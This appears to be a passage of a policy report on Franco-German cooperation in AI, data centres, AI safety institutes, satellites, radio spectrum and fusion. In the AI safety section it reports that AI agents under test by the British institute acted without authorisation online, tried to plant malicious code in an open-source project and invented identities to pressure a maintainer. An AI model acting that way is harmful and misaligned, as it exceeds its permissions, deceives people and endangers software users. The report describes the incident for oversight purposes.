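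Governance could be just as difficult. CFG blamed consensus decision-making for the failings of earlier European ventures and advised against it, but that advice is harder to follow with seven governments than with two. CFG also cited a more encouraging example, CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, where 24 member countries share the facilities.

Europe is far behind in frontier models. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. All three developers are American. The Commission's experts called weaker models an "imperfect substitute" for frontier models, so Europeans who need the best models will still depend on American companies when EFAI opens.

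### AI in industry

Many manufacturers' data is too poorly structured for any AI system to use reliably, which is a more basic problem than access to the best model. Some still keep much of their information in spreadsheets, according to Fraunhofer, Inria and Institut Mines-Télécom's *French-German Executive’s Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence for Industry* (2026), the main Franco-German document on industrial AI.

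The French embassy in Berlin initiated the dialogue, which began in January 2025 with more than 40 participants. Over 100 industry representatives then discussed possible uses of AI with suppliers and researchers. On 17 April 2026 the organisers handed their report to the two governments in Paris, where Thomas Courbe accepted it for France and Beate Baron for the German economics ministry, according to Fraunhofer, the German applied research organisation. It covers seven areas:

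| Area | Main obstacles | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Too little computing power; incompatible services; unclear business case | Build for specific uses; open standards; payment for companies that share data |
| Sovereignty and regulation | No working definition of sovereignty; high cost of European services | Independent EU authority to certify services |
| Healthcare | Slow approval; hospitals earn money from treatments, not from better health | Faster approval with fixed time limits; trials of payment by results |
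| Manufacturing | Poor data; skills shortages; high integration costs for small firms | Joint pilot projects; reusable AI components; help for small firms |
| Media | AI developers' use of copyrighted material | Licences and payment for publishers |
| Energy | Little data sharing; general models too imprecise | Models with built-in knowledge of physics and power grids |
| Agriculture and food | Data scattered across incompatible systems | A working European data space for agriculture |

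Data comes up in almost every area. The participants see Europe's advantage in data from factories, vehicles and power grids, which developers have not yet been able to use for training because companies keep it to themselves or the law protects it. They do not think Europe can copy the American model, in which large technology companies build services on huge central datasets. They plan to persuade companies to share this industrial data through trusted platforms and to pay them according to how much they contribute and how useful it is. Earlier attempts at such platforms showed that the effort is manageable only with automated tools, and the participants concede that these tools are not yet available everywhere.

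They also want governments to encourage the use of services that an EU authority has certified as sovereign. OVHcloud, Scaleway and StackIT, which took part in the infrastructure workshops, would profit directly because they sell European cloud services. The participants warned, however, that overly strict requirements could slow European projects down at the start. The joint definition that the two digital ministries published in June meets part of their request, but buyers must still weigh the criteria themselves.

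In a statement published by idw, a German science news service, the organisers said the report should help to define the industrial projects of the AI IPCEI (Important Project of Common European Interest), the jointly subsidised project from the Toulon agenda. This suggests that the list of projects was not yet final in April 2026. At Brühl, the governments promised to "drive the implementation" of the IPCEI but named no companies, budget or starting date.

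They also promised to identify flagship uses of AI in strategic industries, including car manufacturing, as a "blueprint" for the rest of Europe. The dialogue offers only limited help with this, because none of its seven areas is specifically about cars. The closest is the manufacturing chapter, where the participants recommend capturing experienced workers' knowledge before they retire, predicting when machines will fail, and training models on a company's own data, since general models often add little on a factory floor.

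The carmaker BMW joined a European AI project in December, but through a different partnership. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026) reported that BMW, Airbus and Mistral were among eight groups that pledged to speed up AI development in Europe, with projects that could generate up to €150 billion a year. That figure is a possible future benefit, not promised investment. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reported that Macron announced the initiative with the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten. It is unclear whether BMW's part in it will count as the flagship car project that France and Germany promised.

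### Data centres

At Brühl, the two governments called data centres a prerequisite for Europe's AI ambitions. They want to attract investment, connect data centres sensibly to the energy system, use their waste heat and look for cross-border opportunities, but they named no joint site.

France and Germany promised only to exchange experience on permits, one of the main practical obstacles to building data centres. Each country keeps its own rules, so a company that wants to build in both still has to go through two separate procedures. Participants in the industry dialogue had asked the governments to go further and plan data centres together with power grids and telecommunications networks, because a large data centre can be built only where the grid can supply it.

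The larger sums are at EU level. On 30 July 2026, thirteen days after Brühl, the EU offered €10 billion for companies to build seven AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for developing AI (Associated Press, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, 2026). Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026) put the whole programme at €30 billion but noted that only about €1 billion of this was committed and that the chips would still be American.

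## AI safety: cooperation between the French and German institutes

European users will depend on American frontier models for some time, so the French and German governments also want public experts who can check what those models can do. France set up an institute for this, INESIA, in early 2025. Germany had decided to create its own, DE-AISI, less than six weeks before the two governments agreed at Brühl that the institutes would work together, and DE-AISI had not yet opened.

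### What the governments promised

The Franco-German Ministerial Council put a three-sentence paragraph on AI safety in the part of its conclusions about society, just before a passage on protecting minors online and well away from the promises on frontier AI and data centres. The institutes are to share best practices and "build capability through exchanges of knowledge and expertise". The governments will also deepen their institutional cooperation and contribute to European work on AI safety. They set no deadline, budget or joint project, and do not mention access to models.

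Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security* describes the separate joint statement as a deal signed at the Ministerial Council, under which INESIA and DE-AISI will cooperate with ministries in both countries. According to MLex, the projects already in preparation are also meant to advance a shared voice in the global AI market.

The statement only complements EU and UN frameworks and cannot change the EU's AI Act, so the division of powers under that law stays the same.

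### INESIA: four existing bodies under one name

France founded INESIA, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, in January 2025, shortly before hosting an international AI summit in Paris. INESIA is not a separate legal entity. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) explains that INESIA brings together four organisations. They are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the digital research institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a state unit of data scientists that helps regulators examine digital platforms.

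Two bodies steer INESIA: the SGDSN, which coordinates defence and national security for the prime minister, and the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise. INESIA's tasks are to analyse risks to national security, support the application of AI rules, and evaluate how well and how reliably models perform.

This structure allowed France to start without a new law or a new building, but INESIA's experts answer to four different employers, which may make it harder for a company to show them a confidential model. Inria also has two roles in the Franco-German work, developing AI with DFKI in their new joint centre and helping to test AI as a member of INESIA.

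### DE-AISI: from the June decision to the Berlin launch

Germany's National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided to create DE-AISI on 8 June 2026. According to Wählisch, the issue had gained attention during a public debate about whether attackers could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos against the German financial system. Germany had also endorsed the Seoul Statement of Intent in May 2024, in which governments promised to support such institutes and build links between them. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, point out that Germany then took more than two years to decide.

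DE-AISI is modelled on the UK AI Security Institute, which is known for testing AI models before their release. The day after the decision, digital minister Karsten Wildberger said that DE-AISI should bring together leading experts to quickly test new models, such as Claude Mythos, and advise the government (DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*). Three days later, the American order cut off access to Mythos. When a reporter asked about the order, interior minister Alexander Dobrindt warned that without a role in shaping the technology, "we could very quickly find ourselves among the victims" (DPA's *Minister*, 2026).

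The government asked DE-AISI to analyse the capabilities and risks of advanced models, assess what they mean for cybersecurity in Germany, and work with similar bodies abroad, including to develop common standards, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. The institute will also examine whether German laws are adequate for a crisis, Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported.

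DE-AISI started work in Berlin on 31 August 2026, without a photo call or ceremony, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). For now it is a provisional, "virtual" institution that draws on two existing authorities. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) covers cybersecurity, and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA) covers safety more broadly. According to Invest in Berlin, the two authorities are increasingly looking at the loss of control over powerful systems.

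The government plans to enlarge the institute in a second phase, and has left most of the difficult decisions until then:

- **Mandate.** Bitkom wants DE-AISI to study only the threats that frontier models pose to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at DFKI want it to cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in areas such as employment and healthcare as well. The August announcement leans towards a wider role, because the institute is also to assess the opportunities of AI and pass on security findings to business and civil society.
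- **Budget and staff.** The government does not appear to have published a figure for either. Proposals in the German debate range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, close to the £66 million that the British institute receives.
- **Legal form.** In July the government told parliament that it could not yet give details.
- **Location.** Berlin is settled only for the first phase. The Saarland, which wanted the institute in Saarbrücken, has offered financial help that could include paying its rent for a time, and intends to try again.

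The legal form matters mainly because of pay. A German rule, the *Besserstellungsverbot*, bars federally funded bodies from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees, while AI companies pay far more. Pralle and colleagues recommend a limited company owned by the federal government, like the innovation agency SPRIND, but stress that parliament would still have to exempt it from the pay rule. Bitkom's *AI Security Institute* (2026) asks for the same exemption, and for a legal basis that would eventually give the institute access to classified information.

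### What two institutes can do together

The easiest way for the institutes to cooperate is to agree on test methods. A model's score in a hacking test, for example, depends on how many attempts it gets, which tools it may use and whether its safeguards are switched on. If INESIA allows ten attempts and DE-AISI allows one, they may reach different conclusions about the same model. Exchanging tasks and settings would let them compare results and avoid developing every test twice. The promise to share best practices probably covers this, although the Brühl conclusions do not mention testing.

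In a joint exercise, several institutes run the same tests on the same model and then look for the reasons for any differences in their results. France took part in one on AI agents in 2025, with the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and others. The conclusions contain no commitment to a joint exercise between France and Germany.

Such exercises also need their own safety rules. In July 2026, AI agents that the British institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and was not actively monitoring them, according to Wählisch, who credits it with disclosing the incident. Two institutes that test together would have to agree beforehand who monitors the agents and who can stop them.

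Staff exchange would help DE-AISI most, because it is new and has to compete for scarce experts. A German tester could spend six months with INESIA and bring back methods that are hard to learn from a document. The "exchanges of knowledge and expertise" promised at Brühl could include such stays, but a few video calls would also fulfil the promise.

Sharing access to models is the hardest part of the cooperation. An institute normally gets early access by agreement with a company, and that agreement might not allow a foreign partner to use the model or see detailed results. France and Germany have made no promises about this.

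### The UK–Germany statement and the international network

Germany also issued a statement with the United Kingdom in the summer of 2026. The German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security* reproduces the text, which has much in common with the Brühl paragraph. Both contain the same phrase about building capability through exchanges and mention deepening institutional cooperation. German officials probably worked from one draft for both.

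The British version is more specific, however:

| Form of cooperation | Brühl conclusions | UK–Germany statement |
|---|---|---|
| Common test methods | "Best practices", with no subject named | Best practice on evaluating AI, including its effects on cybersecurity |
| Common research priorities | Not mentioned | Promised |
| Joint test exercises | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, though the teams are to collaborate in new ways |
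| Staff exchange | Only "knowledge and expertise" | Only "knowledge and expertise" |
| Access to models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Contribution to wider work | European efforts | International evidence base |

The statement with Britain also names the responsible ministries, which for Germany are those for digital affairs and the interior. It supports a science and technology partnership under the friendship treaty the two countries signed in 2025. Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security* reported that the two countries would also cooperate on international standards, but the statement does not mention standards.

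Britain is currently a more useful partner for DE-AISI than France. Its institute has a large budget, priority access to computing power and better pay than the rest of the civil service. France's advantage is that it applies the same EU law as Germany. When the French and German institutes agree on how to test a model, they can argue for that method together in Brussels, which the British cannot do from outside the EU.

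Both partnerships belong to a wider network. Wählisch lists comparable institutes in the United Kingdom, the United States, Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the EU. The Seoul Statement gives them the fairly narrow purpose of supporting research, testing and guidance on AI that is available to the public or to businesses. A large network is suited to publishing common methods, but two governments that trust each other can discuss a specific weakness in a specific model, which they would be unlikely to share with a dozen countries.

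The American member's priorities changed in 2025, when the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave more weight to national security and American competitiveness. European institutes therefore cannot assume that the body closest to the American developers will share their priorities.

Governments have continued to stress cooperation since Brühl. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, which the Dutch foreign ministry published on Government.nl on 10 November 2026, states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone.

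### Testing without guaranteed access

Neither institute has a legal right to see an American company's model before its release, nor does the British institute. As Wählisch notes, it depends on companies' cooperation and cannot necessarily make them strengthen their safeguards or delay a release. An institute therefore has a reason to be careful with criticism, because a company that feels badly treated may refuse access next time. Companies can also mention government testing in their reports without disclosing the findings.

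INESIA and DE-AISI can still do a lot without special access. They can test a commercial model after release as ordinary customers, although its safeguards may hide what it could do without them. They can download open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, and examine them as thoroughly as they like. They could also study specialised systems. Pralle and colleagues give the example of models that are trained on genomes and could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. DE-AISI could also help German authorities challenge assessments by companies and foreign institutes, as Wählisch suggests, and this takes expertise more than access.

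They would miss the period before release, when a warning is most useful. A government that learns of a new hacking ability a month early can tell banks and hospitals to repair their systems. Without early access, Germany depends on what partner institutes are willing to pass on, and even the British have found pre-release access difficult to obtain. The order of June 2026 showed that access after release is not certain either.

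DE-AISI's present structure may make companies more reluctant to share information with it. BNetzA, one of its two parent authorities, coordinates the enforcement of the AI Act in Germany and supervises product sectors that previously had no regulator (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). BSI has enforcement powers in information security. A company that voluntarily shows DE-AISI a dangerous flaw might worry that one of these authorities will use the information against it. The government has tried to address this concern by declaring that DE-AISI is not a regulator, but the concern will remain as long as regulators supply its staff.

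In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms for their systems. The French group CeSIA objected that the call lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

### The role of the EU AI Office

The Commission's AI Office has legal powers that the two institutes lack. Under the AI Act it can evaluate general-purpose models and demand access to them, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses. These powers concern models on the EU market, so they probably do not cover a model that an American company uses only internally or does not offer in Europe.

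France and Germany still have reason to keep their own institutes, because national security remains each member state's responsibility. The AI Act deals with risks that affect the EU market as a whole, while a German institute can ask whether a model endangers a particular German power grid. The statement with Britain explicitly respects the AI Office's competences.

It is less clear what should happen when an institute discovers a serious danger. Wählisch wants a formal way to pass test results to an authority that can demand changes, because good research may have no effect without one. Pralle and colleagues want DE-AISI to be clearly separate from the regulators, and suggest that it might share only general findings with BSI and BNetzA, without confidential details about individual developers. BNetzA could otherwise use such details to ask the Commission to act against a company.

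The two recommendations conflict, because reporting findings to the AI Office makes them effective but also gives companies a reason to withhold their models. Germany could reduce the conflict by defining in advance a few kinds of finding that DE-AISI must report, such as a model giving substantial help with building a biological weapon, and keeping everything else confidential. INESIA would need a compatible rule, because otherwise a company could not be sure that a result it had shown DE-AISI in confidence would stay confidential once DE-AISI shared it with INESIA.

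## Space: the IRIS² satellites, radio frequencies and military use

At Toulon, France and Germany promised to write a joint roadmap for space. In the space passage of the Brühl conclusions, the Franco-German Ministerial Council reported that the two countries had convened a high-level working group, but did not mention the roadmap. The group's one explicit task is to pursue four principles that both governments accept for IRIS², the EU's planned communications network. The two governments have also begun joint work on critical space technologies, but did not say which ones or whether the group is in charge of this work.

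They did not say when the group first met or who its members are. The membership matters because several ministries have a stake. In Germany, the research ministry is responsible for space and the digital ministry for frequencies, while the armed forces are to get their own satellites. A group without the defence ministries could agree on everything about IRIS² without addressing the German military constellation, the most awkward space question between the two countries.

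### The IRIS² constellation

IRIS² stands for Infrastructure for Resilience, Interconnectivity and Security by Satellite. The EU wants it to give governments and armed forces secure connections and to provide broadband to companies and households (European Commission, *Commission proposes new authorisation for mobile satellite services*, 2026). Norway and Iceland also take part.

In December 2024 the Commission signed a 12-year concession with SpaceRISE, a consortium of the satellite operators SES, Eutelsat and Hispasat. The operators will build, run and partly fund the network. The Commission and SpaceRISE were still negotiating the design, schedule and price when the two cabinets met at Brühl, and signed an implementation agreement three weeks later, on 7 August 2026, according to *IRIS² reinforced and accelerated as implementation advances* (2026) by the European Space Agency (ESA), which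 oversees the technical development.

The agreement raised the number of satellites from 282 to 348. Of these, 330 will fly in low Earth orbit and 18 in medium orbit. Satellites in low orbit have a shorter signal delay than those in medium orbit, but each covers a much smaller area, so the network needs hundreds of them. The 66 additional satellites will form a separate layer for defence, security and emergency services in the upper part of low orbit. They will increase the secure capacity for governments by 60 per cent within the EU and 54 per cent worldwide.

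The orders followed in September, at the International Space Summit in Paris. Großwald's *IRIS² Low-Orbit Segment Goes to Contract* (2026) reported that Aerospacelab, a Belgian company, will build 264 low-orbit satellites for €2.4 billion. Airbus signed a contract for the 66 military satellites, which are due in 2029. Thales Alenia Space, a Franco-Italian manufacturer, will supply the payloads (the equipment that receives and sends signals) for all 330. Boero's *Coup de boost pour IRIS², avec un contrat de plusieurs milliards* (2026) reported that this contract is worth more than €3 billion. The German company OHB is also part of the industrial team.

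If the Aerospacelab and Thales contracts do not overlap, they total more than €5.4 billion. That excludes Airbus's satellites, the 18 in medium orbit, the rockets and the ground stations. The larger constellation also needs more public money, partly from the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which the member states are still negotiating. Some states are paying extra to cover their own needs. Poland has committed €656 million and Hungary €500 million, and Spain has announced between €1.6 billion and €2 billion. France and Germany were not among the contributors ESA listed in August, although it said other states were considering contributions.

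SpaceRISE plans the first launches by 2029 and will add services gradually from that year. A government that needs a secure satellite connection in 2027 or 2028 will have to use another system.

### The four principles

At Brühl the two governments called IRIS² a first step towards a European "system-of-systems", in which separate space systems would exchange data through it. They agreed on four principles:

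- IRIS² should provide its services on time.
- Its design should follow what different groups of users need in bandwidth, delay, security and reliability. Someone steering a drone needs a short delay, for example, while an embassy sending documents cares more about encryption.
- A commercial approach should attract private investment and competition.
- Public-private partnerships should be the core of the programme, and markets should stay open to other companies.

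The principles come from a joint non-paper titled *IRIS2: A Pivotal Component in the European Space Infrastructure and economic Landscape*. The emphasis on competition and open markets probably mattered to Germany, since none of the three SpaceRISE operators is German.

The August agreement fits the first two principles fairly well, since it confirmed a schedule and the new layer of satellites serves a distinct group of users. It is harder to reconcile with the commercial principle. Armed forces and rescue services want capacity held in reserve for emergencies, and an operator cannot promise that same capacity to paying customers. The governments will therefore have to pay for a larger share of IRIS² if they claim more of its capacity.

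### How a satellite reaches an ordinary phone

The other half of the Brühl agreement on space concerns radio frequencies. Two transmitters that use the same frequency in the same place can interfere with each other, and a satellite's signal covers many countries at once. States therefore coordinate frequencies and orbits through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. France and Germany called the ITU's system the "suitable and valid basis" for all nations and promised to support its role at the Paris summit. It is less clear what they achieved for the ITU there than what the manufacturers gained. Within the limits set at the ITU, the EU and its member states decide which companies may use a frequency in Europe.

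The two governments were mostly concerned with the radio band around 2 gigahertz (GHz), which is valuable because satellites can use it to connect directly to ordinary phones. The industry calls this direct-to-device service.

The main obstacle to such a service is distance. A phone transmits weakly, and a radio signal fades with the square of the distance it travels. Older communication satellites mostly sit in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where they appear fixed in the sky. A satellite at 600 kilometres is 60 times closer, so the same phone's signal reaches it about 3,600 times stronger. With a large antenna, the low satellite can pick up the signal and work like a mobile phone mast in space. But it crosses the sky within minutes, so uninterrupted service requires a constellation in which each satellite passes the connection to the next before moving out of range.

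The 2 GHz band is well suited to direct links between phones and satellites, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Phones would send to the satellite at 1980–2010 megahertz (MHz) and receive at 2170–2200 MHz. Both ranges are next to frequencies mobile networks already use, so chip makers can add them fairly easily. The band is wide enough for internet access as well as calls and text messages.

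### Why the EU has to reassign the band

In 2009 the Commission selected two companies and gave each half of the band. Their legal successors, the American companies Viasat and EchoStar, hold the rights until May 2027. They serve Europe from geostationary satellites, mainly providing internet on aircraft and simple connections for devices such as sensors.

On 27 May 2026 the Commission proposed to choose the operators itself and license them for the whole EU. It decided against repeating the 2008 selection procedure because the old criteria suit geostationary satellites and because the member states issued the licences, which led to differing conditions and fees. It would compare the quality of the applications instead of holding an auction, because it considers a good satellite service worth more to Europe than the auction proceeds. The new rights would last 20 years.

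The Commission wants to divide the band into three equal shares, each with 10 MHz for sending and 10 MHz for receiving:

| Share | Who can get it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Government | An operator owned or controlled from within the EU | Secure communication for authorities and armed forces, integrated with IRIS²; the operator may sell spare capacity |
| EU newcomers | EU-owned or EU-controlled operators entering the market | Commercial services |
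| Open | EU and non-EU operators | Commercial services |

The Radio Spectrum Policy Group, which advises the Commission, considers 10 MHz in each direction the minimum for a broadband service to phones. Each share is exactly that size, so the band has room for three such networks, and under the nationality rules only one could belong to an American company. Other American companies would have to offer simpler services or use different frequencies.

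Another condition could be even harder for American bidders to meet. The Commission wants to exclude any operator that a foreign law obliges to give non-EU authorities access to the data. US law can require American companies to hand over data they store abroad. Depending on how strictly the Commission applies the condition, an American company might fail it even when bidding for the share open to everyone.

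### Wholesale access and a share for IRIS²

France had wanted frequencies for European operators before the Commission made its proposal. Spain raised the issue with French support, according to the Spanish prime minister's office (La Moncloa, 2026). At Brühl, Germany joined France in calling the 2 GHz band a "lever" to strengthen both sovereignty and the market. The two governments cited three non-papers on frequencies. *Frequencies Memo* and *Joint Analysis MSS 2 GHz* deal with this band (MSS means mobile satellite services), and the third covers spectrum management and Europe's role in space more generally.

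The first of their two demands was wholesale access, which requires the company that wins a frequency to sell capacity to others, who then offer the service under their own names. A mobile operator without satellites could buy capacity and connect its customers in the mountains. Without such a rule, the winner could keep the service for its own subscribers or for one favoured partner.

The Commission had already written that commercial applicants should support wholesale access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. France and Germany also want these terms to be proportionate and objectively justified. The added requirements give the satellite company some protection too, because it has to earn back the cost of its constellation and would invest less if competitors could demand capacity at any price.

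Jewett's *European MNOs Team Up for MSS D2D Spectrum in Europe* (2026) reports that four of Europe's largest mobile operators are already working together on a plan for the band. EconoTimes' *European Carriers Explore Shared Bid for EU Satellite Spectrum* (2026) adds that they have not named a satellite partner or said which share they might want. They will need a partner unless they build their own constellation, so good wholesale terms would give them an alternative if their bid fails.

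Second, the two governments want the regulation to make clear that an "adequate portion" of the band is essential for IRIS²'s direct-to-device services. The Commission's proposal reserves a third of the band for a secure government system, but this does not quite meet the demand, because any qualified EU-controlled operator could win that third, including one from outside SpaceRISE. The winner would have to connect its system to IRIS², and the call for applications would determine how closely. The call could require common security standards, a main control station in the EU that forms part of the IRIS² network, or room on the satellites for IRIS² equipment.

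Naming IRIS² outright would guarantee the programme a way to reach phones, and governments could plan their emergency services around it. It would also remove most of the competition for that third of the band. The Commission wants to be able to leave the government share unassigned and start again if no applicant meets the security requirements, which would be harder if the share already belonged to a particular programme.

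A reserved frequency is also of little use without satellites that can transmit on it. The military satellites ordered from Airbus use the Ka band, which has much higher frequencies and requires a special terminal. Somebody still has to build and launch satellites with different antennas to reach ordinary phones at 2 GHz.

### Where the regulation stands

The Commission's plan has come through the first round of negotiations largely intact. On 1 December 2026, ministers from the member states agreed on a common position that would keep two thirds of the band for EU operators and tighten the requirements on security and control (Maci 2026, *Frequenze satellitari, scatto Ue sulla sovranità*). In a statement carried by ELTA (*Europos ministrų ambicija*), the Lithuanian transport ministry described one third as being for IRIS² itself. That is closer to the Franco-German demand than to the Commission's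 wording, although the ministry may have been abbreviating. The ministry also expects further discussion of the conditions for companies to use the frequencies, so wholesale access could still change.

The member states' representatives failed to reach an agreement on 18 November but approved a compromise two days later, according to *Who Can Win Europe's 2 GHz Satellite Spectrum After May 2027?* (Canales, 2026). Canales, an analyst who used to work at Viasat, writes that a draft of that compromise made it easier to qualify for the newcomers' share. The European Parliament's industry committee adopted its own position on 19 November.

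Parliament and the member states must agree on a final text before the current rights expire in May 2027. Lithuania, which will chair the member states' negotiations from January, wants to finish quickly. According to Telecompaper's *EU members confirm plan to reserve 2 GHz spectrum for local players*, the law should allow new licences in early 2027. This looks optimistic, because the Commission can only invite and compare applications once the law is in force.

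Viasat and EchoStar could therefore ask for more time. Parliament would let them keep their rights for two more years, and a member states' draft of 16 November would allow three. During the extra years, that draft would let them offer only the kinds of service they have already provided for at least five years, and they could not transfer or lease their rights. They could keep aircraft online, but could not start a new phone service or pass the frequencies on to Starlink, the satellite network of the American company SpaceX.

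The US government objects to the whole plan. SatNews' *U.S. Ambassador Warns EU of Retaliation Over Satellite Spectrum Reservations* (2026) reported that Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, warned of retaliation in October. He told the Financial Times that the consequences for European companies in the American market could be "very devastating", according to *US threatens EU over plan to limit Starlink spectrum* (2026). The member states went ahead anyway, according to 15min's *Nepaisydama JAV nuogąstavimų, ES toliau vykdo planą dėl palydovinio ryšio dažnių spektro*. Germany has been wary of provoking Washington on cloud services and digital taxes, but on satellite spectrum it has backed a European preference written into law, perhaps because the band is also useful for defence and because one share stays open to American bidders.

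### IRIS² and the German military constellation

The other text of 17 July shows the limits of Germany's support for IRIS². At Nörvenich, the Franco-German Defence and Security Council wrote of connecting "IRIS2 promoted by France and Germany's future national constellation". The phrase is ambiguous, but it must mean that France promotes IRIS² while Germany plans its own constellation, and that the two systems could work together. A few hours later, both cabinets called IRIS² crucial.

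France and Germany already differed over satellites before the July meetings. France has long supported a common European system, while Germany had doubts about IRIS² and wanted military satellites under national command.

A national constellation would let the German armed forces set their own schedule and security rules. In a crisis, dozens of authorities from the participating countries may want IRIS² capacity at the same time, and someone has to decide who gets it first. With their own satellites, the armed forces would not have to wait for that decision.

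The argument against a separate German system is that it would duplicate capacity. A satellite in low orbit cannot stay above Germany, so a constellation that covers the country without gaps has to circle the Earth, and most of its satellites are above oceans or other countries at any given moment. Two such constellations would both have a lot of capacity where their owners do not need it, and they could also compete for the same factories and rockets. The additional IRIS² satellites weaken the case for a separate system somewhat, because they are intended for the same kind of user that Germany has in mind. Germany could reply that these satellites are not due until 2029 and that it would still have to share decisions about them.

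The defence council left this unsettled, and the two states will "actively explore" whether the systems can work together, with the aim of "federated space systems while protecting national sovereignty and services". In a federated system, each owner keeps its satellites, control centre and encryption keys but lets the other's users connect under agreed conditions. The simplest version is a terminal that works with both networks, so that a unit can switch if one fails. A closer link would let the networks pass data to each other in orbit or on the ground. Engineers would need common standards for that, and the governments would have to agree which data may cross and whose traffic has priority.

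This is a reasonable compromise, since the common system still gets some benefit from Germany's money and satellites. It also lets either side reject any particular link on grounds of national sovereignty. The timing is more urgent than the cautious wording suggests, because compatible antennas and software are much cheaper to plan before launch than to add in orbit, and the IRIS² manufacturers have had their contracts since September.

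### Reconnaissance, missile warning and launches

The most advanced of the other military projects is JEWEL (Joint Early Warning for a European Lookout), a system to detect missile attacks. France and Germany promised to continue "the implementation" of all its parts, which is stronger language than they used for linking the constellations.

JEWEL has a part in space, a part on the Earth's surface and a command system. In early warning systems of this kind, satellites with infrared sensors generally detect the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch. Once the engine burns out, the missile is much harder to see from space, so radars on the surface track it. The command system combines the observations, estimates where the missile will land and alerts the people who have to take cover or shoot it down. All three parts have to work for the warning to reach air defence batteries in time.

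The two governments group early warning with missile defence and long-range precision weapons, as capabilities for managing a conflict before it reaches the nuclear level. They also want to bring in more partners, but in a "deliberate approach", which suggests they will choose them carefully. More partners could share the cost and host radars further east or south, but they would also want a say in the design and access to sensitive data. Some of that data could one day feed the military data platform that the council agreed to examine.

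The two states will "continue and intensify" their cooperation on the next generation of reconnaissance satellites, which observe military activity on the ground. They did not say whether they plan to build satellites together or exchange images from national ones. Exchanging images is far easier because each country can keep its own manufacturer, which avoids the kind of industrial question over which the FCAS fighter failed.

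The two governments also promised greater efforts to launch military satellites on Ariane 6, Europe's heavy rocket, and on other European launchers. A state that depends on a foreign rocket can have its launch delayed or refused, even if it controls the satellite on board. The promise does not require European launches, though, and either government may still book a foreign one if a European rocket is late or too expensive. IRIS² will be an early test of European launch capacity, since SpaceRISE still has to procure launches for 348 satellites and military satellites may need rockets at about the same time.

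The weakest promise is to "scrutinize opportunities" for cooperation on active defence in space. The council did not define "active defence", which could cover anything from moving a satellite out of danger to disrupting an attacker's equipment. The threat is real. In October 2026, SatNews reported that a Russian military satellite was shadowing a radar satellite of the Finnish company ICEYE.

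## Fusion and quantum technology: a declaration of intent and a common position

The conclusions of the Franco-German Ministerial Council include only two sentences on fusion and three on quantum technology, but ministers also signed a separate text on each subject that day. France and Germany made promises to each other in the fusion declaration and used the quantum paper to try to influence a law that the European Commission was still drafting. The Commission proposed that law on 25 November 2026, so the proposal can now be compared with what the two countries wanted.

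### How fusion works

A fusion reactor would release energy by joining light atomic nuclei, whereas today's nuclear power stations split heavy ones. The usual fuel is deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When their nuclei fuse, they form helium and a fast neutron, which carries about 80 per cent of the energy. A power station would capture that energy as heat. Because the nuclei repel each other, they fuse in useful numbers only above 100 million degrees, and fuel that hot must not touch the walls of its container.

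In magnetic confinement, strong magnets hold the fuel as a plasma, a thin and electrically charged gas, inside a ring-shaped chamber. The two main designs are the tokamak and the stellarator. A tokamak drives a current through the plasma itself, which makes the machine simpler to build, but the current can collapse suddenly. A stellarator creates the whole magnetic field with twisted coils outside the plasma. The coils are very hard to design and make, but the machine can run continuously.

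In laser fusion, lasers compress a pellet a few millimetres wide so quickly that the fuel burns before it can fly apart. A power station would have to repeat this several times a second. In December 2022 an American laboratory, the National Ignition Facility, got more energy out of a pellet than its lasers had delivered to it, but the lasers had drawn about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the pellet released.

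### The fusion declaration

Research ministers Bär and Baptiste recognised fusion as a "safe, sustainable, and carbon-neutral" contribution to meeting future energy needs and promised to cooperate more closely on research and innovation, according to the German research ministry's release on Silicon Saxony's site. The Franco-German Ministerial Council said the two countries "are establishing a framework for enhanced cooperation", so the framework was not yet complete at the signing.

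The public summaries give no research topics, joint body, deadline or funding amount for this framework, and do not specify whether the ministers mean magnetic confinement, laser fusion or both. The Joint Research Action Plan also has priorities for fusion, so it may contain some of these details. A framework could mean anything from an annual meeting of officials to joint calls for research projects. No joint fusion programme appears to have followed by early December 2026.

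### What each country brings

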